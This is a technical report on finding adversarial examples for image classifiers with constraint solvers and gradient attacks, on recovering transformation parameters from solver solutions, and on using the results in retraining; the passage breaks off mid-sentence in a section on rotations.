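# Adversarial examples recovered from solver solutions, and their use in retraining classifiers

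## What solvers, attacks and retraining each do

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs from a correctly classified image only by a change that shouldn't matter, such as faint noise, a small shift or a slight brightening. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and produced such an image for every sample they tried. Researchers have since looked for adversarial examples mostly by following the derivative of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. Fewer researchers write the search as a set of constraints and give it to a solver, a general-purpose program that either finds values meeting all the constraints or proves that none exist. Any solution describes an image that the classifier gets wrong, and a developer can add that image, with its correct label, to the training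 data. Most experiments with solver-made training images date from 2016 to 2023 and used small networks, many of them trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

### The classifier and its scores

The classifiers are neural networks with fixed weights. Each layer takes the previous layer's output $x$, computes weighted sums $z = Wx + b$, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $y = \max(0, z)$, to each sum. A neuron is called active if its $z$ is positive, in which case it outputs $z$, and inactive if its $z$ is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, also compute weighted sums, each over a small patch of the image.

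The last layer has no ReLU. For each class $i$, it outputs a raw score $f_i(x)$, also called the logit, and the label is the class with the largest score, $\operatorname{argmax}_i f_i(x)$. Networks usually convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, but softmax keeps their order, so a solver can work with the raw scores directly. The score margin between two classes is the difference between their scores. An image keeps its correct label $\lambda$ as long as the margin $f_\lambda(x) - f_\mu(x)$ is positive for every other class $\mu$.

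### Why the solver gets the negated question

Let $G(x)$ be the set of images that some allowed change can make from $x$. The classifier is locally robust at $x$ if no allowed change alters the label:

$$\text{for all } x' \in G(x): \quad \operatorname{argmax}_i f_i(x') = \lambda .$$

The property is local because it concerns one starting image. Most work lets every pixel change in value by at most $\varepsilon$, which gives a box around $x$ (the $L_\infty$ ball). Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, instead use shifts, rescalings and changes of contrast and brightness.

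A statement about all images in $G(x)$ covers infinitely many of them when pixels vary continuously, and testing them one by one would never finish. Its negation needs a single witness:

$$\text{there is an } x' \in G(x) \text{ and a class } \mu \neq \lambda \text{ with } f_\mu(x') > f_\lambda(x') .$$

Constraint solvers handle problems of this form. The variables are the pixels of $x'$, the output of every neuron and the final scores, and the constraints relate them as the network does. This system is called a robustness encoding. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns a satisfying assignment, which gives every variable a value, and the pixel values in it are the counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no allowed change alters the label, so the classifier is robust at $x$. Kouvaros and Lomuscio state as a theorem that, for their encoding, the network is robust for the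 given image and transformation if and only if the constraints have no solution.

A tool that can return either answer is a verifier, and it is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a counterexample when one exists. The same methods can also measure the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest adversarial example. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines this distance as the network's pointwise robustness at $x$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the network stops being robust there.

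### One ReLU as linear constraints

Everything in the network is linear apart from the kink in each ReLU. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which allows linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, can express the kink with one extra variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and a constant $M$ larger than any value the neuron can reach. Kouvaros and Lomuscio use four inequalities:

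$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le z + M\delta, \qquad y \le M(1-\delta).$$

Take $M = 10$ and an active neuron with $z = 3$. With $\delta = 0$ the inequalities become $y \ge 0$, $y \ge 3$, $y \le 3$ and $y \le 10$, which leave only $y = 3$, the correct output. With $\delta = 1$ the last one demands $y \le 0$ while the second demands $y \ge 3$, so that branch is impossible. For an inactive neuron with $z = -2$, setting $\delta = 1$ gives $y \ge 0$, $y \ge -2$, $y \le 8$ and $y \le 0$, hence $y = 0$. Setting $\delta = 0$ would require $y \le -2$ and $y \ge 0$ together. So $\delta = 0$ marks the active case and $\delta = 1$ the inactive one. (The sentence that introduces the constraints in the paper can suggest the reverse; the inequalities themselves settle it.)

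The choice of $M$ matters in both directions. Suppose $M$ were 1 for the neuron with $z = 3$. Then $\delta = 0$ would demand $y \le 1$ and $y \ge 3$, and $\delta = 1$ fails as before, so the encoding would exclude a perfectly real image. The solver could then report "unsatisfiable" for a classifier that is not robust. An $M$ that is far too large is logically harmless but slow. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace it with separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron, $l \le z \le u$. Writing $a$ for their binary variable, with $a = 1$ for active, the two upper limits on $y$ become

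$$y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad y \le u\,a .$$

On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, this took an average of 3.52 seconds per image. Going back to one symmetric constant per neuron, the larger of $-l$ and $u$, raised the average to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing the bounds.

Bounds also remove binary variables. If $l \ge 0$ the neuron is always active over the allowed images, and if $u \le 0$ it is always inactive, so neither case needs a $\delta$. In the same network, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs remained undecided for a typical image. Without this reduction, exact search would be infeasible, because $n$ undecided ReLUs can mean up to $2^n$ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every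 case. Their solver, which uses no big constant, lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily, repairs the disagreements as it goes, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs fail to settle it.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a classifier adjusts its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Backpropagation computes the derivatives of this loss with respect to the weights, and it can do the same for the pixels of the image $x$. A gradient-based attack uses the pixel derivatives to change the image while keeping the weights fixed. Such an attack is a falsifier, meaning that it can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists.

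The earliest of these attacks carries the name of the optimiser it uses, L-BFGS. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change $r$ that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label $t$. Since that problem is hard to solve directly, they minimised a penalised version,

$$c\,\|r\| + L(\theta, x + r, t) \quad \text{with every pixel of } x + r \text{ in } [0,1],$$

and searched over the constant $c$. A small $c$ makes distance cheap, and the search wanders far from $x$; too large a $c$ keeps the image where it was, with its label unchanged. The paper speaks of the minimum $c$, but with $c$ multiplying the distance the closest example comes from the largest value that still changes the label. The method would be exact if the loss were convex. Neural networks are not, so the optimiser can settle in a local minimum, and the example it returns may lie well beyond the nearest one.

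Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimisation with one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the most damaging change that $\varepsilon$ allows. For a deep network, it is a guess based on the gradient at a single point. The loss may rise along the step and fall again before the end, and FGSM tries only the end point. It still often works. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one tested network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible perturbation.

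Taking many small steps corrects much of this. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the repeated version as the basic iterative method (BIM), and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{G(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

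Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point of the allowed set. When that set is a box, $\Pi$ clips each pixel, so BIM and PGD differ only in their starting point. BIM starts at the original image, while Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point in the box.

PGD can still reach a local maximum of the loss where the label has not changed. Restarting from other random points helps. One MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts. They also ran 100,000 starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Exact search by Tjeng and colleagues supports that caveat, because it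 found valid adversarial examples that PGD had missed, especially where the nearest one lay close to the limit $\varepsilon$.

Complete verifiers can also miss adversarial examples because they run out of time. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues left about 16% of the MNIST test set undecided on one network with only 500 ReLUs.

### Retraining and adversarial training

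The simplest way to use the counterexamples from a search is to collect a batch $C$ of them, attach the correct labels, and train further on the original data together with $C$. This report calls that retraining. Its weakness is that the batch stays fixed while the weights change, so the network can learn those particular images and fail on others close by. Only a new search against the new weights will reveal those failures. Bastani and colleagues point out a related problem in evaluation. If the same algorithm supplies the training examples and later counts the counterexamples that remain, the count may drop only because the network has overfitted to that algorithm.

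Adversarial training generates new examples against the current weights throughout. Szegedy and colleagues already kept a pool that they continually refreshed, though producing it with L-BFGS was expensive. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea cheap by giving the loss on clean images and the loss on fresh FGSM images equal weight. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Mądry and colleagues gave the general objective, written here with the allowed set $G(x)$:

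$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in G(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches for the allowed version of each image with the highest loss under the current weights, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. PGD approximates the inner maximization, and an ordinary training step on the resulting images updates the weights. A weak inner search produces a less robust network. With a large $\varepsilon$, for example, networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to them and showed no robustness to PGD.

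A solver would be a stronger inner search, but it is too slow. At 3.52 seconds per image, one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images takes about two and a half days, and adversarial training needs many passes. A plain satisfying assignment also solves a different problem from the inner maximization, because it only has to change the label, by any margin. Some methods do search for the most-violating counterexample.

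### Three meanings of accuracy

Whether retraining helped depends on which accuracy one measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy on randomly transformed images is the share it labels correctly after a random allowed change to each image, so it describes average behaviour. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier labels every allowed version correctly. It cannot exceed clean accuracy if leaving an image unchanged is allowed, and in expectation it cannot exceed accuracy on randomly transformed images.

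Accuracy can be much higher under random noise than under worst-case changes. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits until they were hardly readable, and 51% still received the right label, while no adversarial versions did, even with roughly a sixteenth of that distortion. Training on random changes does not close the gap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a control network with random noise of size $\varepsilon$ on each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Accuracy on clean images can also fall as worst-case accuracy rises. After ordinary training, a wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD.

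That last figure is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since PGD may have missed some adversarial examples. For some MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image had an adversarial example, which gives the exact worst-case accuracy. The table shows accuracies calculated from their error rates for one architecture trained for robustness.

| Allowed change per pixel ($\varepsilon$) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact worst-case accuracy |
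|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

The attack overstates worst-case accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, too little to show up in most comparisons, and by almost ten points at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

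## Reading shifts, scales and brightness from a solver's solution

When a solver may change every pixel independently, its counterexample is a pattern of noise that can only be described by listing every pixel. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted counterexamples that a camera might produce, such as the same digit slightly further left or in brighter light. A box around the image is poorly suited to finding these. In their illustration, a brightened digit that is easy to read lies at an $L_\infty$ distance of 17.16 from the original, while a copy with random noise, whose label is less clear, lies at 16.02. A box wide enough to contain the first image may therefore also contain the second. So they limit the parameters of a transformation $T$ instead, and the allowed set $G(x)$ consists of the images $T[d](x)$ for all $d$ in a domain $D$ of parameter values. They call robustness over this set local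 transformational robustness.

The domain has to be linearly definable. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues define this to mean that finitely many linear constraints over real and integer variables can express it. A range of brightness values and a grid of whole-pixel shifts both qualify.

### Transformations as layers in front of the network

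VENUS, the tool that Kouvaros and Lomuscio built, treats each transformation as an extra layer ahead of the network. The original image enters the first of these layers as a constant, and the transformed image leaves the last one and goes into the network. Each parameter $j$ of the transformation gets its own variable, $\lambda_j$, with a lower and an upper limit:

$$\min\nolimits_j(D) \le \lambda_j \le \max\nolimits_j(D).$$

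(In this notation $\lambda$ is a transformation parameter and $\mu$ a contrast factor, and $\ell$ will be the correct class.)

Contrast and brightness need one equation per pixel,

$$t_{u,v} = \mu\, x_{u,v} + \nu ,$$

where $x_{u,v}$ is the original pixel, $t_{u,v}$ the transformed one, $\mu$ the contrast factor and $\nu$ the brightness. All pixels share the same $\mu$ and $\nu$. A MILP cannot contain the product of two variables, and $\mu\, x_{u,v}$ looks like one. But the encoding concerns one particular image, so $x_{u,v}$ is a known number. For a pixel of 0.9 the equation is $t = 0.9\mu + \nu$, which is linear.

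This approach needs a new encoding for every image. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, met the same restriction when they checked a prototype Airbus classifier with another verifier, Marabou. Their brightness layer adds one number to every pixel, so one extended network works for all images, and the pixels can also carry independent noise. For contrast, either the image or the contrast factor must be constant, so they fix the image and build a separate network for each one. They see no immediate way to add noise to the image as well.

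Their contrast also differs slightly from that in VENUS. It scales pixel values around a fixed grey level $m$, so that $t = m + c(x - m)$. This is the VENUS formula with $\mu = c$ and $\nu = (1-c)m$. Multiplying by $c$ without adding $\nu$ leaves only black unchanged, and brightens every other pixel value when $c > 1$. A contrast value read from one tool's solution can therefore give the wrong image in another tool.

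Such extra layers have become common. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) also uses them for hue, saturation and lightness. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) apply the idea to blurring and cite the 2018 paper as one of its origins. The image is again constant, so the result stays linear in the parameter.

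### Shifts and scale factors

A shift does not fit the form $\mu x + \nu$, because changing it changes which original pixel lands at each position. Kouvaros and Lomuscio list the allowed shifts and give each one a binary variable $\delta_d$. Two constraints govern these variables:

$$\sum_{d \in D} \delta_d = 1, \qquad \sum_{d \in D} d_j\, \delta_d = \lambda_j \ \text{ for each parameter } j .$$

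The first constraint ensures that exactly one shift applies. The second copies that shift into the $\lambda$ variables. For example, if the $\delta$ for the shift $(3,-1)$ equals 1, then $\lambda_1 = 3$ and $\lambda_2 = -1$. A domain of one pixel in each direction, $[-1,1]^2$, contains nine shifts, and $[-9,9]^2$ contains 361.

The shifted image is then a sum in which all terms but one vanish:

$$t_{u,v} = \sum_{(a,b) \in D} x_{u+a,\,v+b}\; \delta_{a,b} .$$

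The pixel at $u$ takes its value from $u+a$, so a positive $a$ moves the picture towards lower indices. Scale factors work in the same way. Subsampling by a whole number $d$ replaces each $d \times d$ block with its average, and zooming by $d$ repeats each pixel over a $d \times d$ block:

$$t_{u,v} = \sum_{d \in D} \operatorname{mean}\big(\text{block}_d(u,v)\big)\, \delta_d , \qquad t_{u,v} = \sum_{d \in D} x_{\lceil u/d \rceil,\, \lceil v/d \rceil}\; \delta_d .$$

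The paper's index range for the block starts one pixel too early, apparently by mistake. The averages are known before the solver starts, so both sums are linear.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio don't specify how to fill the pixels that enter at the edge after a shift, or the rest of the frame when subsampling by 2 shrinks a 28 × 28 digit to 14 × 14. Their zoom formula starts from the top-left corner, so at a factor of 2 the network receives an enlargement of the upper-left quarter of the image. Anyone rebuilding an image from the parameters has to use the encoder's conventions, because a library routine that zooms around the centre would produce a different picture.

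### Combining transformations

Once two transformations follow each other, the second no longer receives constants. Suppose a contrast change comes first and a shift second. Every term of the shift's sum then multiplies a variable pixel by a binary $\delta$. Products of this sort have an exact linear form, which *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives for any bounded variable times a binary one. For $w = \mu\delta$ with $\mu$ between $\mu^L$ and $\mu^U$, it is

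$$\mu^L \delta \le w \le \mu^U \delta, \qquad \mu^L(1-\delta) \le \mu - w \le \mu^U(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta = 0$, the first pair makes $w$ equal to 0. If $\delta = 1$, the second pair makes it equal to $\mu$.

The order of the layers affects the size of the program. With the shift first, the transformed pixel is

$$t_{u,v} = \mu \sum_{(a,b)} x_{u+a,\,v+b}\,\delta_{a,b} + \nu = \sum_{(a,b)} x_{u+a,\,v+b}\,(\mu\,\delta_{a,b}) + \nu ,$$

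and the pixels inside the sum are constants again. Nine shifts need nine new variables $w$, one for each product $\mu\,\delta_{a,b}$. With contrast first, the products involve the pixels themselves, and a direct encoding needs one for each combination of shift and pixel, which is about 7,000 for nine shifts of an MNIST digit. Both orders give the same image, apart from whatever fills the edge, so the cheaper one loses nothing.

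If contrast multiplies pixels that already carry independent noise, the encoding contains products of two continuous variables. The standard replacement for such a product is the McCormick inequalities, four linear constraints that bound its value. *Exact and Approximate Schemes for Robust Optimization Problems* (2022) explains that they are exact when one factor is at one of its limits, as a binary variable always is, but otherwise are in general only a relaxation. For example, suppose the contrast factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the pixel from 0 to 1. At a factor of 1 and a pixel of 0.5, the true product is 0.5, but the inequalities allow any value from 0.25 to 0.75. A solver can use a wrong value in this range to make the classifier fail, which produces a spurious counterexample.

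Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that their result covers any finite composition of their transformations, though they do not write out the constraints for the products. The claim holds as long as every product has a binary factor or the encoder can rewrite it to have one.

### The misclassification constraint

The remaining constraint asks for a wrong answer. Some class other than $\ell$ must score at least as high as $\ell$, and it does not matter which. One binary variable per class would do, but VENUS uses fewer, by writing the number of the winning class in binary. For ten digits it needs four binary variables, $b_1$ to $b_4$. Let $h(j,b)$ be the number of places in which the binary form of $j$ differs from $b$. Since the digits of $j$ are constants, $h$ is linear in $b$: a place where $j$ has a 0 contributes $b_k$, and a place where it has a 1 contributes $1 - b_k$. With $c$ classes, numbered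 from 0, the constraints are

$$f_\ell \le f_j + M\, h(j,b) \quad \text{for every class } j \ne \ell ,$$

$$h(j,b) \ge 1 \quad \text{for } j = \ell \text{ and for every unused number } j \ge c .$$

Suppose the correct digit is 3 and the solver sets $b$ to 0111, which is 7 in binary. For $j = 7$ the difference is 0, so $f_3 \le f_7$ must hold. For $j = 5$, or 0101, one place differs, and $f_3 \le f_5 + M$ has no effect if $M is large enough. The second line rules out 3 and the numbers 10 to 15, which don't represent digits. The inequality also allows a tie, which may not be a misclassification.

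The same technique handles max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps the largest value in each small block. For a 2 × 2 block, two binary variables select one of the four inputs. The output must be at least as large as all four inputs and no larger than the selected one, so it equals the maximum.

### From a solution to an image

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper combines these parts into one program and shows that robustness is equivalent to that program having no solution. The program's constraints fix the input to $x$, encode the transformation and the network, and require misclassification. Its objective is the constant 0.

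For one direction of the proof, suppose the program has a solution. The values of its $\lambda$ variables form a parameter setting $d$ in the domain. Because the constraints reproduce the transformation and every layer exactly, the scores in the solution are those the real network computes for $T[d](x)$. The misclassification constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as $\ell$, so, leaving ties aside, the network mislabels $T[d](x)$. For the other direction, suppose some $d$ in the domain changes the label. Setting each $\lambda_j$ to $d_j$, running the network on $T[d](x)$, and copying every neuron's output into its variable gives values that meet all the constraints, so the program has a solution. This direction makes the method complete, and it needs an $M$ that is large enough everywhere.

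The first direction also gives a recovery procedure. A developer reads the $\lambda$ values from the solution, applies the transformation with those values to the original image, and runs the network on the result. The solution also contains the transformed pixels, which are identical to this image if the arithmetic is exact. The parameters are shorter and easier to interpret than the pixels. For example, "one pixel to the left and 8% darker" gives the developer an idea of what the network has failed to learn.

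A three-pixel image is enough to see the whole procedure. Let the pixels be (0.1, 0.9, 0.65). The picture may stay in place or move one pixel to the left, with the last pixel repeated at the edge, and the brightness $\nu$ may lie anywhere in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The classifier computes $f_A = \max(0,\, t_2 - 0.5)$ from the second pixel and always gives class B the score 0.1. The original gets a score of 0.4 for A, which is the correct label. The transformation constraints are

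$$\delta_0 + \delta_1 = 1, \quad \lambda = \delta_1, \quad -0.1 \le \nu \le 0.1,$$

$$t_1 = 0.1\delta_0 + 0.9\delta_1 + \nu, \quad t_2 = 0.9\delta_0 + 0.65\delta_1 + \nu, \quad t_3 = 0.65 + \nu .$$

The smallest value that $t_2$ can take is 0.55, so the ReLU is always active and $f_A = t_2 - 0.5$. The misclassification constraint becomes

$$0.9\delta_0 + 0.65\delta_1 + \nu - 0.5 \le 0.1 .$$

If the picture stays in place, the classifier answers B only when $\nu \le -0.3$, which is outside the range, so the answer is always A. If the picture moves, any $\nu \le -0.05$ in the range is enough. Suppose the solver returns $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\nu = -0.08$, which means a shift of 1 and a brightness change of −0.08. The shift turns the image into (0.9, 0.65, 0.65), and the brightness change turns that into (0.82, 0.57, 0.57). The classifier then gives A a score of 0.07 and B a score of 0.1, so the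 answer is B. The shift alone is not enough, because A would still score 0.15.

Every $\nu$ from −0.1 to −0.05 solves this program, and because the objective is constant, the solver may return an extreme change even when a milder one is also a solution. Elboher and colleagues use binary search over repeated verifier calls to find the mildest failing contrast. This works because a counterexample for one range is also a counterexample for any wider range that contains it, and a proof of robustness for a range covers every narrower range within it. For combinations of noise and brightness, they trace the corresponding boundary across a grid, where they inferred 59% of the answers without calling the verifier.

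### The perturbation layer

Real objects do not move by whole pixels. After a shift of half a pixel, each new pixel is a blend of two or more old ones, and the encoding above has no variable for that. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried to write the blending, called interpolation, as a MILP and found that it needed too many binary variables. Instead they insert one more layer between the transformations and the network, with two inequalities per pixel:

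$$-\rho \le p_{u,v} - t_{u,v} \le \rho .$$

The network now receives $p$, which may differ from the transformed image $t$ by up to $\rho$ at each pixel. If $\rho$ is large enough, $p can equal any interpolated image. An "unsatisfiable" result then proves robustness to fractional shifts under any interpolation rule, which is a stronger guarantee than encoding one particular rule would give. The noise layer comes after the contrast change, so it adds noise to $\mu x + \nu$ and creates no product of continuous variables.

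However, a "satisfiable" result becomes weaker, because the misclassified image the solver found is $p$, while the $\lambda$ values describe only $t$. In the three-pixel example, with the brightness range narrowed to $[-0.02, 0.02]$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the solver can choose the shift and $\nu = -0.02$, which gives $t = (0.88, 0.63, 0.63)$, and then lower the second pixel to get $p = (0.88, 0.58, 0.63)$. Class A scores 0.08 on $p$, and the classifier answers B. The image rebuilt from the parameters is $t$, on which A scores 0.13 and the classifier is right.

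$p$ is not a fractional shift either. With linear interpolation, moving the picture left by a fraction $s$ of a pixel gives the second position the value $0.9 - 0.25s + \nu$, which is at least 0.63 for every shift from 0 to 1 and every allowed brightness. The classifier is therefore robust to all of these transformations, yet the encoding has a solution. Theorem 1 does not apply here because the network in its proof has no perturbation layer between the transformation and the original layers.

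When $\rho > 0$, two images can therefore be recovered. The network misclassifies the image read directly from the pixels $p$ in the solution, but that image may not be a shifted or brightened version of any image. The image rebuilt from $\lambda$ is a transformation of the original, but the network must be run on it to check whether it is misclassified. Anyone who retrains on such images, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio later did, has to decide which of the two to add to the training set.

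Kouvaros and Lomuscio suggest setting $\rho$ to the variance of the image, but this is too small if variance has its statistical meaning. For example, the variance of (0.1, 0.9, 0.65) is about 0.11, but a half-pixel shift gives the first position a value of 0.5, which is 0.4 away from both whole-pixel results. In general, linear interpolation along one axis can require a radius of half the largest difference between neighbouring pixels. At the edge of a pen stroke, this radius is close to 0.5. The guarantee is nearly unattainable at that size, given how often FGSM already succeeded on MNIST with half that radius.

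### VENUS on 100 digits

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested one MNIST network with 1,481 nodes and 93% accuracy. It has a convolutional layer with three 15 × 15 filters and 2 × 2 max pooling, then an output layer with ten scores. They selected 100 images that the network classified correctly and gave the commercial solver Gurobi up to 200 seconds for each query. The table shows their results and the largest number of images that could be robust in each row, which is the number found robust plus the number undecided. They list two ranges for contrast and brightness without labelling them. The range around 1 must be the contrast factor, because a factor of 0.01 would turn the image black.

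| Transformation | Domain | Decided | Average time (s) | Robust | Robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $[-1,1]^2$ | 5 | 48 | 0 | 95 |
| Translation | $[-3,3]^2$ | 63 | 15 | 0 | 37 |
| Translation | $[-5,5]^2$ | 87 | 26 | 0 | 13 |
| Translation | $[-7,7]^2$ | 90 | 22 | 0 | 10 |
| Translation | $[-9,9]^2$ | 90 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Subsampling | $[2,3]$ | 97 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Subsampling | $[2,5]$ | 96 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
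| Subsampling | $[2,7]$ | 95 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Subsampling | $[2,9]$ | 96 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Subsampling | $[2,11]$ | 93 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Zooming | $[2,3]$ | 94 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Zooming | $[2,5]$ | 90 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Zooming | $[2,7]$ | 97 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Zooming | $[2,9]$ | 96 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Zooming | $[2,11]$ | 96 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Photometric | $\nu$ 0.01 to 0.03, $\mu$ 0.99 to 1.01 | 100 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
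| Photometric | $\nu$ 0.01 to 0.05, $\mu$ 0.97 to 1.03 | 100 | 8.23 | 2 | 2 |
| Photometric | $\nu$ 0.01 to 0.07, $\mu$ 0.9 to 1.1 | 100 | 8.36 | 2 | 2 |
| Photometric | $\nu$ 0.1 to 0.5, $\mu$ 0.7 to 1.3 | 100 | 10.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Photometric | $\nu$ 0.1 to 0.7, $\mu$ 0.5 to 1.5 | 97 | 5.51 | 0 | 3 |

Nearly every decided image failed. But the robust counts for subsampling and zooming cannot all be right if every row used the same 100 images and the same $\rho$. By the rule about nested ranges, the seven images reported as robust to subsampling by any factor from 2 to 9 must also be robust to factors 2 and 3. VENUS found none robust there and left only three undecided, so at least four images have contradictory results. The zooming rows conflict in the same way, with seven images reported as robust on $[2,9]$ and seven on $[2,11]$, but at most five that can be robust on $[2,7]$. The translation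 and photometric rows are consistent. The fourth photometric range does not contain the first three because its brightness starts at 0.1.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not comment on the conflict. Their description suggests that they used the same 100 images for all experiments. Any of four things would explain the numbers: a different selection of images in some rows, a different $\rho$ in some rows, a misprint, or an $M$ too small for some neurons. The overall finding holds under any of the first three explanations, since no subsampling or zooming row allows more than 17 robust images. An $M$ that was too small would have hidden failures, so correcting it could only lower the robust counts.

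The value of $\rho$ matters more for interpreting the failures, but the paper does not give it for these runs. The first translation row strongly suggests that it was above zero. Without a perturbation layer, the nine shifts in $[-1,1]^2$ produce nine images, and running the network on them would settle the question in a fraction of a second, yet VENUS left 95 of the 100 images undecided after 200 seconds each. The first photometric row also suggests that $\rho$ was above zero, because 98 digits failed under a contrast change of at most 1% and a brightness change of at most 0.03. That would be surprising for a network with 93% accuracy if $\rho$ were zero. Some of the failures in the table may therefore be due more to pixel noise than to the transformation named in the row.

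This is plausible because, in later measurements on other networks, noise was far more damaging than changes in lighting. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) used an extended version of VENUS to test a Boeing network that locates runway markings and has about 1.6 million non-linear elements. VENUS proved 16 of 20 images robust to brightness changes of up to 0.05 in either direction. With independent noise of only 0.001 per pixel, it proved none robust, found counterexamples for eight and reached the three-hour limit on twelve. The number of images proved robust never rose as the ranges widened in those experiments. Elboher and colleagues likewise found that their runway classifier, with roughly 8,000 ReLUs, was considerably more sensitive to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.

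Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that their network changes its answer even for small transformations. The subsampling and zooming rows do not support this, because their smallest factor is 2. If VENUS zooms as the formula is written, a factor of 7 shows the network only the 4 × 4 pixels in the top-left corner, which are almost always blank in MNIST digits. The network must then give the same answer for nearly every image, so only digits with that label, perhaps ten in a hundred, can count as robust, and failing the test is little evidence against a classifier.

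The solver also decided more images when the translation domain was wider, from 5 with nine shifts to 90 with 225 or more. Kouvaros and Lomuscio suspect that this is due to optimisations inside Gurobi that apply only in some cases. A simpler cause also contributes. A wider domain contains every counterexample in the narrower one and usually more, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds, whereas to prove robustness it has to rule out every possible counterexample.

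Some of these questions don't need a solver. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, observe that stored images have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so many parameter values produce the same picture after rounding. Their tool, VeriVis, generates each distinct picture once and runs the classifier on it. Brightness needs at most 511 settings and contrast at most 65,536, regardless of the size of the image or the network. The tool can also test commercial vision services whose weights are secret. For a single transformation of a stored image, trying every distinct result is as complete as solving a MILP, so it seems unfair that Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe this as a heuristic search that cannot guarantee to find every misclassification. Constraints become useful when parameters combine, since brightness and contrast together allow up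 to 33 million pairs of settings. They are most useful when each pixel can vary independently, because even a 28 × 28 greyscale image has $256^{784}$ possible versions, far too many to list.

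## Recovering rotations and blurs from approximate encodings

A whole-pixel shift only moves pixels, so an encoding can list all the shifted images and let the solver choose one. A rotation interpolates between the original pixels, and its angle varies continuously, so a MILP cannot express the resulting pixel values exactly. Methods published since 2019 instead place linear bounds on these values. The bounds also allow values that no rotation produces, so the solver can return an angle at which the classifier is actually correct.

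### One pixel as a function of the angle

To fill a position in the rotated image, a program turns that position back by the angle, which gives a sampling point in the original, and blends the four pixels around that point. The usual blend, bilinear interpolation, gives more weight to nearer pixels. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow one pixel of an MNIST digit through this calculation. Their coordinates start at the centre of the image and put pixels at odd numbers, so neighbours are 2 apart. For position (5, 1) and an angle $\varphi$, the sampling point is

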